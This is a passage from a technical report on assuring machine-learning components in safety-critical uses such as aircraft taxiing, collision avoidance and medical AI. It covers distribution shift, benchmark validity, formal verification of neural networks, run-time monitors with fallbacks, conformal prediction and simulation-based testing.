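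D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the test set but have learned different things. The training data do not determine how a network should handle pixelation, so its handling depends on chance. This is compatible with the accuracy line because Miller and colleagues' models differed by tens of points, enough for a trend to show, while the 50 copies differed by a fraction of a point.

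D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a network that looks for diabetic eye disease. They trained ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies differed more on these images than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images from the new camera (287 against 3,712) was unlikely to explain the increase. The evidence is weaker for a network that classifies skin conditions. Its ten copies differed more on some skin types than on the whole test set, but only one of the four types showed a difference that chance did not readily explain, and D'Amour and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory.

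Underspecification makes it harder to infer how the version in service will behave from experiments on the tested version. A developer can retrain a network on the same data, get the same test score and still deliver a network that handles images from a clinic's camera differently. The remedy is to repeat the experiments on every version. Developers can also train several copies and keep the one that does best under the changes that matter to the user. Since the copies have the same ordinary test score, choosing among them this way does not lower that score.

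They still need a reliable way to compare the copies. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examined methods for correcting networks that rely on misleading features. On one dataset, corrected networks with similar validation scores performed noticeably differently on the test data, and some did worse than the uncorrected network. Choosing the network with the best validation score also gave the best test result when researchers knew which images contained the misleading feature, but it was about as good as choosing at random when an automatic tool estimated which ones did.

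### Changes nobody thought to test

D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks. Doctors had drawn the marks on the skin around suspicious lesions, so in the training photographs ink often appeared with cancer. A tester who suspects this can easily check by photographing the same lesion with and without ink. Adding fog, blur and noise to the photographs would not have revealed the reliance on ink.

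The National Academies committee makes the same distinction. Developers can arrange the training data to break a misleading correlation they anticipate. They can look for unanticipated ones with explanation tools, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced an output. If a tool highlighted the ink, for example, that would suggest an experiment. The committee warns that these tools require a lot of human labour, and somebody still has to notice that the highlighted region is odd.

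Results for one change also don't necessarily carry over to another. Koh and colleagues cite research in which networks that were robust to computed corruptions were not robust to a change of dataset. They mention a training method that made networks more robust on a standard image collection but consistently less robust on real satellite images.

### Larger models and broader training

Developers now often start with a model already trained on a large, varied dataset and train it further for their own task. The broad training usually raises accuracy on both familiar and new data, but whether it narrows the gap between the two depends on the task. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, networks first trained on ImageNet were more accurate on satellite images, but their accuracy on familiar and new data followed the same line as that of other networks. On animal photographs, it followed a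 different line. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints may have helped with photographs from new cameras, whereas satellite images are always taken from above.

*nnFoundation* (2026) reports results for models that outline organs or lesions in three-dimensional medical scans. The score, out of 100, measures how well the model's outline overlaps with the correct one. A model trained from scratch scored 70.4 on scans that differed from its training data, which was 87.4% of its score on familiar scans. Broad training raised the score on new scans by 4.5 points, but raised the percentage retained by only 1.4 points. From these figures, the gap between familiar and new scans was about 10 points without broad training and about 9.5 with it. The broadly trained model is clearly better at an unfamiliar hospital, but its user should expect almost the same drop from the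 laboratory score as before.

Broad training also seems to help more with artificial shifts than with real ones. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), broad training raised a small image network's accuracy from 62% to 82% on datasets whose shifts researchers controlled, but only from 54% to 62% on real-world datasets. With a training method designed for new data, the gains were 23 points on the controlled datasets and 17 on the real-world ones. A laboratory that reports results only for artificial shifts may therefore overstate the benefit to a user.

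The drop in performance is sometimes small. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested broadly trained models that make predictions from tables of data, such as credit records. Performance was generally lower on shifted data. It dropped most for the models that had learned from real tables, by an average of about 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The drop was much larger for predicting lead exposure in children from different social backgrounds than for predicting voting in different places.

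For driving, *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports how altered images affect DriveVLM, a vision-language model (one that takes in images and text) used here to plan the vehicle's path. The collision rate is the percentage of planned paths that would hit something.

| Images | Average path error | Collisions within 1 second | Collisions within 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.69 m | 0.07% | 0.59% |
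| Severe fog | 0.82 m | 0.07% | 0.94% |
| Severe rain | 0.75 m | 0.08% | 1.00% |
| Severe snow | 0.92 m | 0.07% | 1.04% |
| Severe darkness | 0.94 m | 0.07% | 1.14% |

The alterations hardly change the collision rate within one second but raise the rate within three seconds by 60% to 90%, so a test covering only the first second would have missed the problem. Even mild darkness raises the three-second rate to 1.03%. Mild rain causes a larger path error than severe rain, so an operator can't assume that the model is safe in light rain because it copes tolerably with heavy rain. The collisions are calculated from planned paths, and a real vehicle would replan as it moved, so the percentages are not crash rates.

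Results for one vision-language model may not apply to another. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects of degraded images varied between models, datasets and types of input, both for accuracy and for how far the models' stated confidence could be trusted. A recent technique for improving the models during use helped some of them, but not consistently.

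*ObsDriveBench* (2026) replaces simulated weather with camera, lidar and radar recordings of real bad weather, and labels how well each sensor could observe each object. The labels let an analyst separate visible objects that the model missed from objects that the camera could not see. More training might fix the first kind of miss, but the second calls for another sensor or a lower speed.

*Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) argues that aerial detectors still have trouble with new regions and that existing test collections mix up several causes. If most images of one region also come from one period, a drop in accuracy could be due to the place or the date. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) cites recent tests in which even broadly trained models for remote sensing imagery handled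 some kinds of shift better than others. A mine-clearance team planning to use one of these models in a new country would therefore need test images from that country.

### Altering medical questions

Researchers can run similar experiments on language models by rewriting the question. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) made a simpler change by removing pictures. Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, with and without the scan or photograph that accompanied each question. Models that scored similarly with the pictures scored very differently without them. Scores fell steeply on one journal's questions but stayed fairly stable on the other's, which suggests that models can answer many questions in the second set from the text alone. A hospital would therefore learn little about a model's ability to read scans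 from a high score on that set.

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) changed how the patient's story was told. When the text became emotionally charged, GPT-5's score on the main index fell from 6.53 to 3.98. When the testers introduced contradictions into 40 cases, GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgement in five where the other three models kept theirs. But all four models judged urgency equally well, changing their answers only about 5% of the time. A model could therefore be acceptable for sorting patients by urgency but unsuitable for reading an upset patient's account. Newer models have since appeared and would need the same tests.

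If changing an input changes the answer, that is an error only if the edit should have made no difference. *CivWorldBench* (2026), which tests how language models forecast events in simulated worlds, uses both edits that should affect the forecast and placebo edits that should not. The models changed their forecasts just as much after placebos as after real edits. Without the placebos, a tester might have concluded that the models were using the evidence.

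### Predicting success on real tasks

All these experiments measure performance on test questions or images. Whether that performance predicts success on a user's real tasks depends on the benchmark's validity. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) found that models with strong scores on established tests struggled with tasks in invented languages. One had scored 95.3% on a test of everyday reasoning in which models choose the right ending for a passage. The paper's explanation is that some established tests don't measure the ability they are supposed to. It cites earlier work in which scores on school mathematics problems fell after researchers made controlled changes to the problems.

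*On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found that models ranked higher on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, did not necessarily rank higher in LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer. This is limited evidence about how well models do real work, because people may prefer a wrong answer.

Agreement between rankings can also mislead, because a generally stronger model tends to do better at everything, so almost any two tests will correlate. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) therefore tests whether commonsense scores improve predictions of performance on practical tasks beyond what a model's size and its scores on tests of other abilities already predict. It makes these predictions for model families that were not used to fit them. This is a sensible standard for a user choosing between two test suites, since a suite that meets it adds information beyond model size.

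More encouragingly, CivWorldBench found that scores in its simulated worlds correlated with scores on real-world forecasting, and that general ability alone explained the relationship less well. This result comes from the benchmark's own developers and applies to forecasting, so it needs independent confirmation before anyone relies on it elsewhere. The choice of validity test also matters, because *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that tests of internal structure disagreed with tests of predictive power for benchmarks of economically useful work.

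A user can run a small validity study by comparing candidate models' benchmark scores with their results on a sample of the user's own tasks. With only five models, the correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.60 for eleven models. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the benchmark ranks the models correctly, and the best of them might still fail too often for the mission.

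## Proofs about networks and safeguards during operation

Tests and experiments run a model on particular inputs, so the model may still fail on an input that nobody tried. Formal verification can rule this out for inputs that an engineer can describe mathematically. The engineer defines a region of inputs, such as all encounters in which another aircraft is within a certain distance, and specifies a property that the network's output must have everywhere in that region. A program called a verifier then searches the region for an input that violates the property. It may find one, called a counterexample, prove that none exists, or run out of time before doing either.

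### Checking collision-avoidance advice

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot of memory for a certified aircraft computer. Researchers then trained 45 small networks that could replace the table in less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. It takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, the other aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

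An earlier certification effort had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argue that this cannot rule out bad advice from the networks, because there are always untested inputs between the tested ones. They built a verifier, also called Reluplex, to check all inputs at once.

The difficulty comes from each network's 300 rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If an analyst knew which units were on (had positive inputs), the network would reduce to linear equations, and the standard simplex algorithm could solve the problem quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of on and off, or about 2×10⁹⁰.

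Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by guessing values for all the units and repairing the ones that don't fit. Katz and colleagues demonstrate it on a network with one input x, two ReLUs and the output

y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

Suppose an engineer asks whether an input x between 0 and 1 can produce an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at zero. Because the output is too low, Reluplex raises it to 0.5, which requires the first ReLU to output 0.5. That ReLU's input is still zero, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5 as well, which requires x to be 0.5. The second ReLU then receives −0.5 and correctly outputs zero. All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is an input that produces an output in the required range.

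Now suppose the engineer asks for an output above 1.5. The first ReLU can output at most 1, and the second always outputs zero, so y cannot exceed 1. This proves, without sampling, that no input between 0 and 1 produces such an output.

In a larger network, repairs to some units fail repeatedly. After five attempts to repair the same unit, Reluplex splits the problem into one case where the unit is on and another where it is off. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the units produced limits tight enough to determine whether each remaining unit was on or off.

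They checked ten properties. The table gives seven of them, and Reluplex proved the other three, each for a single network.

| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
| Similar | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, counterexamples for 35 |
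| Other aircraft directly ahead (two properties) | Advice is never "clear of conflict" | Both proved for 42 networks |
| Other aircraft near, approaching from the left | Advice is "strong right" | Proved for 1 network |
| Large vertical separation | Advice is never a strong turn | Out of time on 1 network |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | Advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Counterexample for 1 network |

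The 35 counterexamples to the second property were harmless. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice, and the developers decided this was acceptable, so the mistake was in the property. The counterexample in the last row was a real error, because the network disagreed with the original table. Katz and colleagues say that retraining will address it, but retraining changes the weights, so an engineer would have to prove all the properties again.

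Even a network that satisfied all ten properties could give advice that leads to a collision, since none of them describes what happens after the aircraft turns. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of the positions from which a collision cannot occur. Without that analysis, the proofs cover the network's outputs but do not establish mission outcomes.

### Present scale

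The annual VNN-COMP competition measures progress in neural network verification. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*), and eleven entered in July 2026 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

The 2026 round included 186 pairings of an ACAS Xu network with one of the ten properties, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three verifiers settled all of them, including the property that Reluplex could not settle. Reluplex had needed about 110 hours for its proofs of the first property alone, although the newer programs also benefit from graphics processors.

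The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. Its results varied considerably between tasks.

| Task | Numbers per input | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advice | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
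| Small photographs (vision transformers) | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Objects in images (reduced YOLO) | 8,112 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic signs | about 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) reported that verifiers were slow, worked only on small networks of a simple type and did not scale to real aerospace models. Verifiers have since proved cases on VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, so size alone no longer rules out a proof. However, some of the 18 VGG-16 cases alter only one pixel. More than a third of the vision transformer cases remained unresolved, even though those networks are tiny by current standards, with fewer than 80,000 parameters. No verifier proved any of the traffic-sign cases.

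The maintenance task comes from the aerospace company Collins and includes properties an engineer might need in practice. One kind requires the predicted remaining life of a part to stay within an expected range when sensor readings are within given ranges. Another requires the prediction to move in the right direction when a reading changes. These properties are easy to write because each input is a measurement with a physical meaning.

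Proofs also depend on the verifier being correct. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer in the main track, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors, even though its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. But the organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance. They count a claimed proof as wrong only if another program produces a valid counterexample, so they can miss a false proof.

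On the vision transformer task, a verifier called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 cases, compared with 123 for the winner. ACT had settled only 49 of 200 cases on another image task, and it gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. Its vision transformer result could be an advance or an error. The competition had little chance of exposing a false proof because the task's designers had removed the cases for which they could find counterexamples. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

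Rounding also casts doubt on proofs about networks, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while a real network runs on a computer that rounds them. Katz and colleagues kept the rounding error in Reluplex small but did not guarantee correct results. Ladner and colleagues note that a borderline counterexample may be valid when the network is executed one way and invalid when it is executed another way. An engineer can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter property than the mission needs.

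### Regions that nobody can write down

To prove that a network detects pedestrians, an engineer has to define the region of inputs that show a pedestrian. Nobody can write this definition down, because it would have to specify which combinations of pixel values depict a person in any clothing, posture or light, and anyone who had it would have little need for the network.

Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take one image x and a small distance δ, and check that the network gives the same label to every image x′ for which

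|xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel value i

A typical δ is between 1/255 and 8/255 of the brightness range. The larger value is about 3%, so an ordinary change from noon to dusk can take an image far outside the region. Durand and colleagues similarly object that noise on individual pixels can represent sensor errors but not changes in brightness or scale. One competition task involves camera movements, but these are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, whereas the taxiing aircraft described earlier travels 1.5 metres between images.

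Larger regions also take longer to verify. For one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 but took about four hours with δ = 0.1.

Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained to make proofs possible. The standard version of one network labelled 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and the verifier could also prove robustness for 66.0% at δ = 2/255. A version trained for δ = 8/255 labelled 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

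These percentages are still test scores. A proof about one photograph doesn't cover the next one, so the 66.0% is an estimate from a sample and, like any other test score, depends on the user's conditions. Local robustness also doesn't mean that a label is right, because a network that misses a pedestrian in one image and in every image close to it still counts as robust there.

One way to describe a larger set of images is to train a second network that generates them. A competition task does this for an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that represent other variation in the scene, so the verifier has to consider only four numbers. α,β-CROWN settled all 60 cases, 59 of them with proofs. Each proof showed that the controller's output stayed close to that of a simple linear formula. But the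 proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If it never generates images of standing water, the proofs don't cover a taxiway with standing water on it.

Language raises the same problem. In another task, the researchers reworded sentences, converted them into lists of 30 numbers, and drew a box around each group of lists. The verifier proved that a classifier classified every point in the box correctly in 418 of 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and a patient's unusual wording may fall outside every box.

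Engineers can also write the requirement for the network's outputs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) does this for TaxiNet, a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. It models the controller and the aircraft's movement, and derives the conditions the network's estimates must meet for the aircraft to stay safe. Engineers don't have to define every image of a taxiway, but they still have to check whether the estimates meet those conditions, for example while the aircraft is moving.

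### Handing control to a trusted fallback

In run-time assurance, a monitor can take over from a learned component. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), for example, describes an unmanned aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. Each image contains 360 × 200 pixels in three colours, or 216,000 numbers. A network with more than two million parameters estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading differs from the runway's. A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer.

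The hazard is that the aircraft leaves the side of the runway. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) lists two possible causes: the controller malfunctions and steers away from the centreline, or the line is faded or covered and the camera cannot detect it. According to *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), the aircraft should stay on the runway without a pilot's help at night, in rain, in crosswinds and in poor visibility.

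A run-time assurance design for this aircraft could work as follows:

1. The network and controller steer the aircraft in normal operation.
2. A monitor measures the aircraft's position independently, for example by satellite navigation, and compares it with the edge of the runway.
3. A switching rule tells the monitor when to take over, early enough for the fallback to work.
4. The fallback brakes in a straight line until the aircraft stops.

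The switching rule follows from simple geometry. Suppose the aircraft travels at speed v with a heading error θ, the monitor needs a time t to react, and the aircraft needs a distance d to brake. Before it stops, it will move sideways by

(v·t + d) · sin θ

An aircraft travelling at 15 metres per second and heading 10 degrees off course moves about 4.8 metres sideways before it stops, given half a second to react and 20 metres to brake. The monitor must therefore take over while the wheels are at least that far from the edge, plus an allowance for error in the measured position. At 2 degrees, one metre is enough. A fixed margin would have to suit the worst heading error, so it would cause unnecessary stops when the error is smaller.

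If the monitor and the fallback work, the aircraft stays on the runway whatever the network outputs. Engineers can then focus their proofs on a few lines of conventional code, in line with Johnson and Butler's advice about unmeasurable quantities. Durand and colleagues' design for camera-based landing also uses conventional software to limit and monitor the network's output. Developers can similarly place fixed constraints on a software agent's actions.

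The argument fails if the monitor shares the network's weakness. A monitor that took its position estimate from the same camera could accept a wrong estimate when the centreline was hidden. It would still catch a controller that steered the wrong way, so it would protect against only one of the two causes.

### The taxiing demonstrations

DARPA, the American defence research agency, funded much of this work through its Assured Autonomy programme. The programme aimed for continual assurance, in which engineers give provisional assurance of a system when they design it and then keep monitoring, updating and evaluating it in operation.

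Cofer, Amundson and colleagues presented run-time assurance for learning-based aircraft taxiing in 2020. In 2022, Cofer, Sattigeri and colleagues reported a flight test of a collision-avoidance network that also used run-time assurance. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites both as earlier work. The progression from taxiing to flight is significant because an aircraft can stop on the ground but not in the air.

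A separate study of an experimental Boeing taxiing system shows why protection is necessary. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used a flight simulator to search for conditions that made the system fail, and found some in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. Retraining on the results removed several failures and improved overall performance. Engineers can also use failures found this way to test a monitor.

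*Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, a 2022 talk at the High Confidence Software and Systems Conference, describes a flight demonstration that used run-time assurance to "guarantee" that a collision-avoidance network showed no unintended behaviour. Such a guarantee can cover only the behaviour the monitors check, and only if their measurements are right. A demonstration can show that the switch works in flight, but it provides little evidence of how often the switch would fail. Even if a monitor caught all 30 provoked failures, the 3/p rule would support only the claim that it misses fewer than about one in ten.

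### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A position monitor reacts only once the aircraft is off course. Engineers can get an earlier warning from the novelty detectors described above, also called out-of-distribution detectors. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 works on monitoring and uses the term out-of-distribution for novel objects, anomalies, corrupted images, data that have drifted over time, and inputs designed by an attacker.

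A typical detector scores how unfamiliar each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but produces more false alarms. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs raise no alarm, then report how many unfamiliar ones the detector catches. On an aircraft that records ten images per second, a 5% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average. The designers would have to combine alarms over several images, and they would face the same clustering problem as with the No Entry signs.

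The detection rate depends heavily on which unfamiliar images the researchers choose. A runway is much easier to distinguish from a photograph of a cat than from a runway with new markings. A high detection rate on cat photographs is therefore weak evidence of a high rate on runways with new markings.

Naveed and colleagues explain that correct answers are often unavailable during operation, so engineers monitor changes in the inputs and outputs instead. This can miss what they call concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. If an airport gave an existing marking a new meaning, the images would look familiar, but the network would misinterpret the marking. An input can also be unfamiliar but harmless, such as an image of a runway beside unusually coloured grass.

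Engineers can monitor the operating conditions as well. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* applies this to a self-parking car. The safety requirement is that the car must not hit a pedestrian while moving. The designers trace the causes of a collision to conditions such as fog, light and speed. While the car is driving, sensors measure these conditions, and a probabilistic model uses them to calculate how far the pedestrian detector can be trusted.

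The paper also uses simulation results to learn the limits within which the car may operate, and these limits need checking. In dry weather at 60 km/h, under certain light and visibility conditions, one learned rule places the car outside its permitted conditions and the next places it inside. The first rule is probably missing a condition. But if that rule applies only to speeds up to about 57 km/h, the rules would forbid driving at 50 km/h and allow it at 60. A monitor built on them could let the car drive in conditions it was supposed to avoid.

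### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction expresses a model's uncertainty as a set of labels that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. A monitor can then hand over control when the set contains more than one label, for example both "sign" and "no sign".

The method needs n labelled examples that the developers did not use for training. For each, they calculate a score s that is higher the worse the correct label fits the model's output, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to that label. They sort the scores and take as a threshold the one in position

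k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where α is the accepted chance of leaving out the right label. For a new input, the set contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. With 999 examples and α = 0.05, k is 950. If the new example comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 possible positions, so the chance that it is within the threshold is at least 95%.

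Conformal prediction works for any model, however large or inaccurate, although a poor model will produce large prediction sets. Ladner and colleagues mention that one verifier includes a method based on conformal prediction because it works better on large networks, but that the method's guarantees are only probabilistic.

Strict limits still require a lot of data. For the sign detector's limit of 2×10⁻⁴, the developers need at least 4,999 examples. With fewer, the prediction set must contain every label to keep the guarantee. The guarantee is also an average over all the samples they might have drawn, so even with 4,999 examples, there is about a 37% chance that their particular threshold leaves out the right label more often than the limit allows. To reduce that chance to 5%, they need about 15,000 examples, the same number as the 3/p rule gives.

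The examples must also be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and the new example could have been any of them. A distribution shift breaks this condition. Suppose one calibration image in ten shows fog, and the sets contain the right label for 94% of clear images and 54% of foggy ones. The average is the promised 90%, but it falls to 74% for a user who meets fog half the time. Successive images from one approach are also not exchangeable with images from different approaches. If an object belongs to none of the model's categories, no set can contain the right label.

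### How many errors get past the monitor

Suppose a model makes an error on one demand in 1,000, and a monitor catches a share c of its errors. The error rate that remains is

0.001 · (1 − c)

If a model makes ten errors in 10,000 demands, a monitor that catches 90% of them leaves one. If conditions change and all ten errors are of a new kind, of which the monitor catches only 20%, eight remain. The system's error rate is then eight times as high, although the model's own rate is the same. If half the errors are of the new kind, an average of 4.5 remain.

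The 90% figure therefore needs as much evidence as the model's test score, but developers usually measure it on errors they already know about. Operators can compare alarms across a fleet to look for new kinds of error, but an error that triggers no alarm will not appear in those records.

False alarms affect the mission too. Suppose the monitor also takes over on 2% of the demands that the model would have handled correctly. In 10,000 demands, it reduces undetected errors from ten to one but interrupts about 200 correct operations, so the number of demands completed normally falls from 9,990 to about 9,790. A user who can easily try again will probably accept this, but for a user with only one chance, the monitor makes the mission safer and less likely to succeed.

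### Missions without a safe fallback

These figures assume that nothing goes wrong after a takeover. If the fallback itself leads to a loss with probability f, the total rate of losses is

e(1 − c) + f · [e·c + a(1 − e)]

where e is the model's error rate and a is the false-alarm rate. The monitor reduces losses only if f is smaller than the share of alarms that are genuine. In the example, nine of about 209 alarms are genuine, so the fallback must fail in fewer than 4.3% of takeovers. If the monitor catches only 20% of errors, the limit is about 1%.

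Stopping easily meets that limit for a car in a car park. It may not for soldiers halfway across a minefield, where halting leaves them under fire. An aircraft taking off is soon moving too fast to stop on the runway. When two aircraft are converging, flying straight on may cause a collision. ACAS Xu could return to its original lookup table, but the aircraft would then need the memory that the networks were meant to save.

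A person is not automatically a safe fallback either. The taxiing aircraft covers 46 metres before its pilot reacts. A doctor who takes over from a diagnostic system needs time to examine the patient, and a small clinic may have no doctor at night.

Designers can sometimes move the decision earlier, while a fallback still exists. The aircraft can check its sensors and the weather before its take-off run, and the battalion can test the detector on the local ground before anyone enters the lane. Other missions allow a partial fallback, such as slowing down to get more images of an unclear object, or using a second sensor that works on a different principle. Early checks don't help with a problem that first appears after the point of no return. If the user cannot abandon the mission then and no other system can complete it, the learned component has to meet the safety objective alone for that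 part of the mission. The testers need enough trials under those conditions to show that it does.

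## Simulation, flight trials and operational tests

Some missions have no safe fallback, and practising them for real can injure people or destroy equipment. Developers therefore run most early trials in a simulator, a program that calculates how the vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings behave and gives the results to the learned component in place of real data. They can crash a simulated aircraft thousands of times and simulate weather that a test pilot might wait years to encounter.

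### Searching for rare failures

Running trials faster does not change the failure rate per trial, so estimating a low rate still takes many trials. Suppose a sign detector fails on one simulated sign in 10,000. Engineers who choose signs and weather at random, in realistic proportions, need about 1.4 million runs to estimate the failure rate with a standard error of 8% of that rate.

Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. The engineers simulate dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then give each failure a weight that corrects for this:

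P(failure) ≈ (1/N) · Σ e(xᵢ) · P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

N is the number of runs, and e(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails in run i and 0 if it does not. P(xᵢ) is how often the conditions in that run occur in the user's missions, and Q(xᵢ) is how often the engineers simulate them.

Suppose one sign in 100 is faded and one in 50 has a low sun behind it, independently, and the detector fails on half the signs with both problems and on no others. The failure rate is then one in 10,000. If the engineers simulate each problem independently in half of 1,000 runs, about 250 runs have both and about 125 end in failure. Each failure has a weight of (0.01/0.5) × (0.02/0.5), or 0.0008, so the estimated failure rate is 125 × 0.0008 / 1,000 = 10⁻⁴. This estimate is as precise as one from the 1.4 million runs. An airport with twice as much low sun can use the same 1,000 runs and double the weights, which gives an estimate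 of 2×10⁻⁴.

The method can also be badly wrong without warning. Suppose the detector also fails on one in 10,000 clean, well-lit signs, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure rate is then almost twice as high. But only about 250 of the 1,000 runs contain such signs, so there is a 97.5% chance that the detector doesn't fail on any of them. The estimate then stays near 10⁻⁴, and its margin of error still looks small.

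Adaptive stress testing suits failures that develop over several seconds. A learning algorithm chooses the disturbances in the simulator step by step, such as gusts, sensor noise or the movements of other vehicles. Over many attempts, it tries to maximise a score such as

score = Σ log P(xₜ) − penalty

Here P(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. The penalty is zero if the system fails, and otherwise grows with the system's distance from failure. The most probable failure therefore gets the highest score.

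Suppose an aircraft leaves the taxiway if the gusts over four seconds add up to 4 units, and the gust in each second follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Either one gust of 4 followed by calm or four gusts of 1 would cause the failure. Leaving out constants, the log probability of a gust of size x is −x²/2, so the single large gust lowers the total by 8 and the four small ones lower it by 2. The four small gusts are therefore e⁶, or about 400, times as likely, and a tester who tried only violent gusts would miss them.

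The search can find a failure for engineers to study and fix, but it does not give a failure rate because it does not count the other ways to fail. If it finds nothing, the system may be safe or the algorithm may have searched badly. The search can also turn up errors in the simulator, such as a wheel that loses all grip at one particular speed, so engineers should try to reproduce a failure by other means before they redesign anything.

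### How well the simulator matches reality

Importance sampling and adaptive stress testing both rely on the simulator's physics and on the probabilities it assigns to each condition. Engineers can base the physics on measurements. For example, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) uses a model of the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 on which American researchers test automatic pilots. The model's builders used flight data to work out how the aircraft responds under various flight conditions, then combined the results into one model that includes time delays. Such a model is most trustworthy near the conditions in which the aircraft has been flown.

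To measure the match, engineers can replay the control inputs from a real flight in the simulator and compare the two paths at T moments:

error = √[ (1/T) · Σ (real position − simulated position)² ]

A small error shows that the aircraft model is accurate for that flight. It is weaker evidence about a learned pilot, because replayed inputs don't respond to the aircraft's motion. When the pilot is in control, a slight difference in position can change its next command, which changes the position again. Engineers therefore also need to have the pilot fly the same task many times, both in simulation and in real flight, and compare the range of outcomes.

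A simulator can match real trials well on average and still have a large error in its failure rate. Suppose a simulated aircraft's distance from the centreline has a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the aircraft leaves the taxiway if it strays 4 metres to the left. If the distances follow a normal distribution, it leaves the taxiway about once in 32,000 runs. If the real standard deviation is 1.2 metres, it does so about once in 2,300 runs, or 14 times as often. Engineers need roughly 50 real runs to tell 1.2 metres from 1 metre. They need about 800 to detect a standard deviation of 1.05 metres, which would still double the failure rate. These failure rates also assume that the normal distribution holds 4 metres out, where engineers may have no data.

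*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) shows how hard it can be to find the cause of a mismatch between simulation and flight. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. The researchers used it to train a controller in simulation to steer an aircraft into a moving target. In early flights, the interceptor had trouble keeping another aircraft in its field of view, and the researchers could not tell whether the controller or the vision system was at fault. They then removed the vision system from the test by using a virtual target. The controller could intercept this target, and they concluded that it had transferred from simulation to flight.

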